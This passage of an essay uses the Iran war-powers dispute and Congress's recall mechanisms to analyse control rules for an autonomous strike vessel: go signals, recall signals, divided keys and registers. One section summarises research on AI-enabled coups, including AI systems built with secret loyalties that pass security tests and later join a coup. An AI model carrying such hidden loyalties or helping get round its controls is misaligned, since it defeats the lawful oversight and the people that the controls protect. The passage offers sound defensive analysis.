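A day before the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators that the clock "pauses or stops" in a ceasefire. By 7 April, 36 of the 60 days had passed, so a paused clock would have had 24 left when the fighting resumed in July. According to O'Brien, Shane and Satter (2026), in *Trump notifies Congress of new war against Iran*, Trump reported the new strikes in a letter dated 10 July, which gave the administration another 60 days. Counting from that letter, a paused clock would have run out on 3 August and a new one on 8 September. *The War Clock Never Stopped*, a commentary by the government watchdog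 group POGO, denied that this was a new war. Anderson (2026) wrote in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* that the administration was still pursuing the war in late November.

A timer on the vessel leaves less room for this kind of argument, since it counts hours and needs no definition of hostilities. But a unit whose vessel was nearing its limit could still get around the timer by closing the mission in its records and sending the same orders by radio as a new mission with a new limit. To prevent that, the limit would have to run from the day the vessel sailed or from the last decision by the political authority, even if the unit declared a new mission.

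The deadline's expiry changed some votes in Congress but did not lead to any forces being withdrawn. Before the war's 60th day, Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said he would not support military action beyond it without authorisation. Seven attempts in the Senate and two in the House to end the war had failed, but on 19 May the Senate voted 50 to 47 to bring such a measure out of committee, and on 3 June the House passed another by 215 to 208. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, listed the administration's decision to fight on past the deadline among the causes of this shift, along with the war's unpopularity and Trump's success in defeating some Republicans in primary elections.

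### Congress's weakened recall signal

The 1973 law used both rules. Its clock was meant to end a war if Congress stayed silent, and another clause let Congress end one sooner by sending the equivalent of a recall signal to a president who wanted to fight on. That clause requires the president to withdraw forces from unauthorised hostilities whenever both houses direct it by *concurrent resolution*, which the president cannot veto because it does not go to the president.

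The Supreme Court undermined that clause on 23 June 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and the government suspended his deportation. Immigration law let either house of Congress reverse such a decision by itself, and the House did so. The court held that Congress could change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Nobody has tested the war powers clause in court, but according to Anderson, the conventional wisdom is that the same reasoning defeats it.

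Congress agreed on a substitute that year. The Senate can now quickly take up a *joint resolution* ordering a withdrawal, which would have the force of law. But the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, instead of 51 and 218. Congress has passed two of these resolutions, on Yemen in 2019 and on Iran in 2020, and Trump vetoed both. Congress made a similar change to the National Emergencies Act in 1985, and Trump vetoed two attempts to end his border emergency in 2019. Under both laws, Congress now needs far more votes to stop a president than it did originally.

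On 23 June 2026, 43 years to the day after *Chadha*, the Senate adopted the House's resolution on Iran. CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026) called it the first such measure to pass both chambers. Trump ignored it, according to Murray in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*, and the White House disputed its validity. This is comparable to the vessel receiving a recall signal that fails authentication.

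Later attempts did worse. The House passed another resolution in July by 214 to 208, which Axios' *House rebukes Trump's war in Iran* (2026) described as largely symbolic. The Senate rejected House-passed resolutions by 49 to 50 in September and by 48 to 51 in November, after voters had punished the president's party in elections. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reported that Senator Thom Tillis, who had supported the September measure, opposed the November one as "just a statement from Congress". Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 but will not have the votes to override a veto.

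Anderson thought that such statements could still have legal effects. The executive branch defends a president's power to use force without permission partly by pointing out that presidents have done so for two centuries and Congress has rarely objected. It treats that silence as consent, so a resolution opposing a war could weaken its argument. Some judges have also suggested that they might hear a war powers case if Congress as a whole clearly opposed the president. An advocacy group, NIAC Action, sued in September to have the war declared unconstitutional (Hurowitz, 2026, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*). The group may struggle to show a specific injury of its own, a requirement that has defeated many such suits.

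Congress has a stronger hold through funding, which lapses unless Congress renews it, and a president cannot veto a bill that Congress never passes. Senator Tim Kaine said that Democrats were considering using the next funding bill to limit the war. But a lapse in funding is a clumsy way to stop one operation because it can shut down much of the government. It also would not stop a vessel that had already sailed with its fuel and weapon on board.

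A vessel that sailed on day 50 of an unauthorised war would attack on day 70, ten days after the legal deadline. Its owners could respect the law by setting its permission to attack to expire on day 60 unless there was proof that Congress had voted to continue the war. Somebody would still have to decide when day 1 was, so the dispute over the Iran clock could move to the office that programs the vessel.

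### Approving and vetoing

Psychologists and engineers have compared people who must approve a machine's proposals with people who can only veto them. Pilots and drone designers call the first arrangement *management by consent* and the second *management by exception*. These resemble the go-signal and recall-signal rules, since a machine waiting for consent does nothing if the operator is silent.

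In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked 12 people to find targets with one, two or four simulated drones. Sometimes participants did everything by hand, sometimes the computer waited for their approval, and sometimes it went ahead unless they stopped it. For half the participants the computer's advice was always right. For the others it was wrong 5% of the time, and they were not told this. Participants performed clearly better when the computer needed their approval than in either of the other modes, though the effects of requiring approval on workload and trust depended on the other conditions.

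People can also consent to an action without noticing a problem with it. Olson and Sarter, in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001), had 30 airline pilots fly eight simulated descents. Each descent included an air traffic control instruction that either contradicted itself or led the aircraft's automation to do something inappropriate. The pilots could refuse, but they often missed the conflict, particularly when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. A go signal requires an official's approval, but the official may not notice that the mission has changed.

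Defaults also influence people who have plenty of time. Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Only 42% agreed when they had to opt in, but 82% stayed in when they were donors by default, even though changing the answer took seconds. This suggests that an official who is unsure about a mission may accept whatever happens if she does nothing.

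None of these experiments involved ministers renewing a military order over three weeks. The drone operators and pilots were watching events as they happened, whereas a minister would be reading someone else's summary. The evidence modestly supports requiring approval, and more strongly supports designing the approval so that people notice what they are approving. The request could show what has changed since the last signature, such as new talks or a new use for the depot, and the minister could be asked to give a reason to continue.

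A government could also check whether leaders are really deciding on renewals by counting refusals. In the voyage model, leaders change their minds on about 10% of missions. At that rate, the chance of 50 missions passing without a refusal would be about 0.5%, so such a record would mean either that leaders rarely change their minds or that nobody is reading the requests. Planting requests to renew missions that should obviously end, as Ruff and colleagues planted bad advice, would help to tell these explanations apart.

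Asking the president for 21 daily signatures would probably make careless signing more likely. The president could instead sign once a week, and a duty officer could send the go signal each day under that week's permission. The vessel could still detect a broken link when a daily signal failed to arrive, and the officer could stop sending the signal as soon as the president changed her mind. But the officer could also stop sending it on his own.

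### If a small group holds the signal

Both rules rest on the assumption that whoever sends the signals is acting for the lawful government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar questioned this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, arguing that advanced AI could allow a few people, or even one, to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and some refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of a special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Leaders who could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to them would no longer need that cooperation.

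Davidson and colleagues described two other dangers. The developers of an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed their security tests and later joined a coup. A few officials could also gain exclusive access to systems that were better than people at planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. The researchers' argument is mostly about systems more capable than today's, and nobody has staged a coup of the kind they describe. The problem also arises with the much less capable depot vessel, because it has no crew who could refuse.

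Suppose a group of officers takes over the capital on day 10 and seizes the only key that can sign messages to the vessel. If they want the depot destroyed, they send go signals under positive control, or send nothing under continue-unless-recalled. If they want the mission to stop, they withhold the go signal or send a recall. The rule changes whether they need to send a message, but they control the vessel under either rule as long as the link works.

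The rule matters more when the group holds the vessel but does not keep the key.

| Who sent the vessel, and who holds the only key | Positive control | Continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
| The group does both throughout | The group decides | The group decides |
| The group sent it, then lost the key to the government | Turns back if the government does nothing | Attacks unless a recall signal arrives |
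| The group sent it but never had the key | Turns back at the first window | Attacks unless a recall signal arrives |
| The government sent it, then lost the key to the group | The group decides | The group decides |

Positive control therefore protects better against an unauthorised launch. The conspirators would have to hold the key until day 21, not just for the few minutes it takes to launch the vessel, so other people would have nearly three weeks to notice and take the key back. This protection disappears if the officers who can launch the vessel can also sign its go signals, an arrangement a small unit might find convenient.

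### Dividing the keys

A government can make a seizure harder by dividing the power to sign. The vessel could accept a go signal only if two officials in different offices had signed it, so the conspirators would have to control both officials or obtain both keys. Nuclear crews have long worked under a similar rule that no one person may act alone.

Requiring two signatures makes a wrongful abort more likely, because either signer can be ill, travelling or opposed. Suppose each official is available on 95% of days, independently of the others, the link never fails, and one missed signal ends the mission. A single signer would complete all 21 daily renewals on about 34% of voyages. Requiring two signers would cut this to 12%. Accepting any two of three would raise it to 86% and still stop any official from acting alone. In practice, absences would often have a common cause, such as an attack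 on the capital, so the figure for two of three would be lower.

The choice of officials matters as much as their number. If a president can dismiss all three and immediately appoint friends, the split offers little protection against the president. Giving a key to congressional leaders would be a stronger check, but it would probably face constitutional objections related to those in *Chadha* and the argument that the president alone commands the armed forces. A country with a cabinet government might instead require the signatures of the prime minister and the defence minister.

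Recall signals need the opposite arrangement, in which any one of several officials can send a valid recall. A group would then have to control all of them to block a recall. But each extra official could also end a lawful mission by mistake, under pressure or out of disagreement. With five officials, each having a 1% chance of sending a wrongful recall during a voyage, about 4.9% of missions would end that way. A recall also has to be final for that voyage, or a group holding the go keys could reverse it. These rules don't help in a blackout, because the vessel can't receive a recall.

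Officials can use a recall key only if they know about the mission. A register of vessels at sea would list each one's target, what it does when it hears nothing, its last permission, its expiry date and the people who could stop it. Several institutions could hold copies, and an incoming president would receive one on the first day in office. Congress's annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons are too infrequent to replace such a register.

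A register would be valuable to an enemy who stole it. The government could reduce this danger by sealing the targets and showing most readers only how many vessels are out and when their permissions end. A group launching a vessel secretly would also not want to register it. The vessel's software could prevent it from leaving port without a code from the registrar, but that would make the register another key and give another official the power to obstruct a lawful mission.

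Divided keys and registers fail if a programmer has hidden an instruction in the vessel's software to obey somebody else, because a person with a secret key doesn't need the official ones. Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers audit AI systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would probably confine a hidden key to part of the fleet, but it would also give auditors more software to examine.
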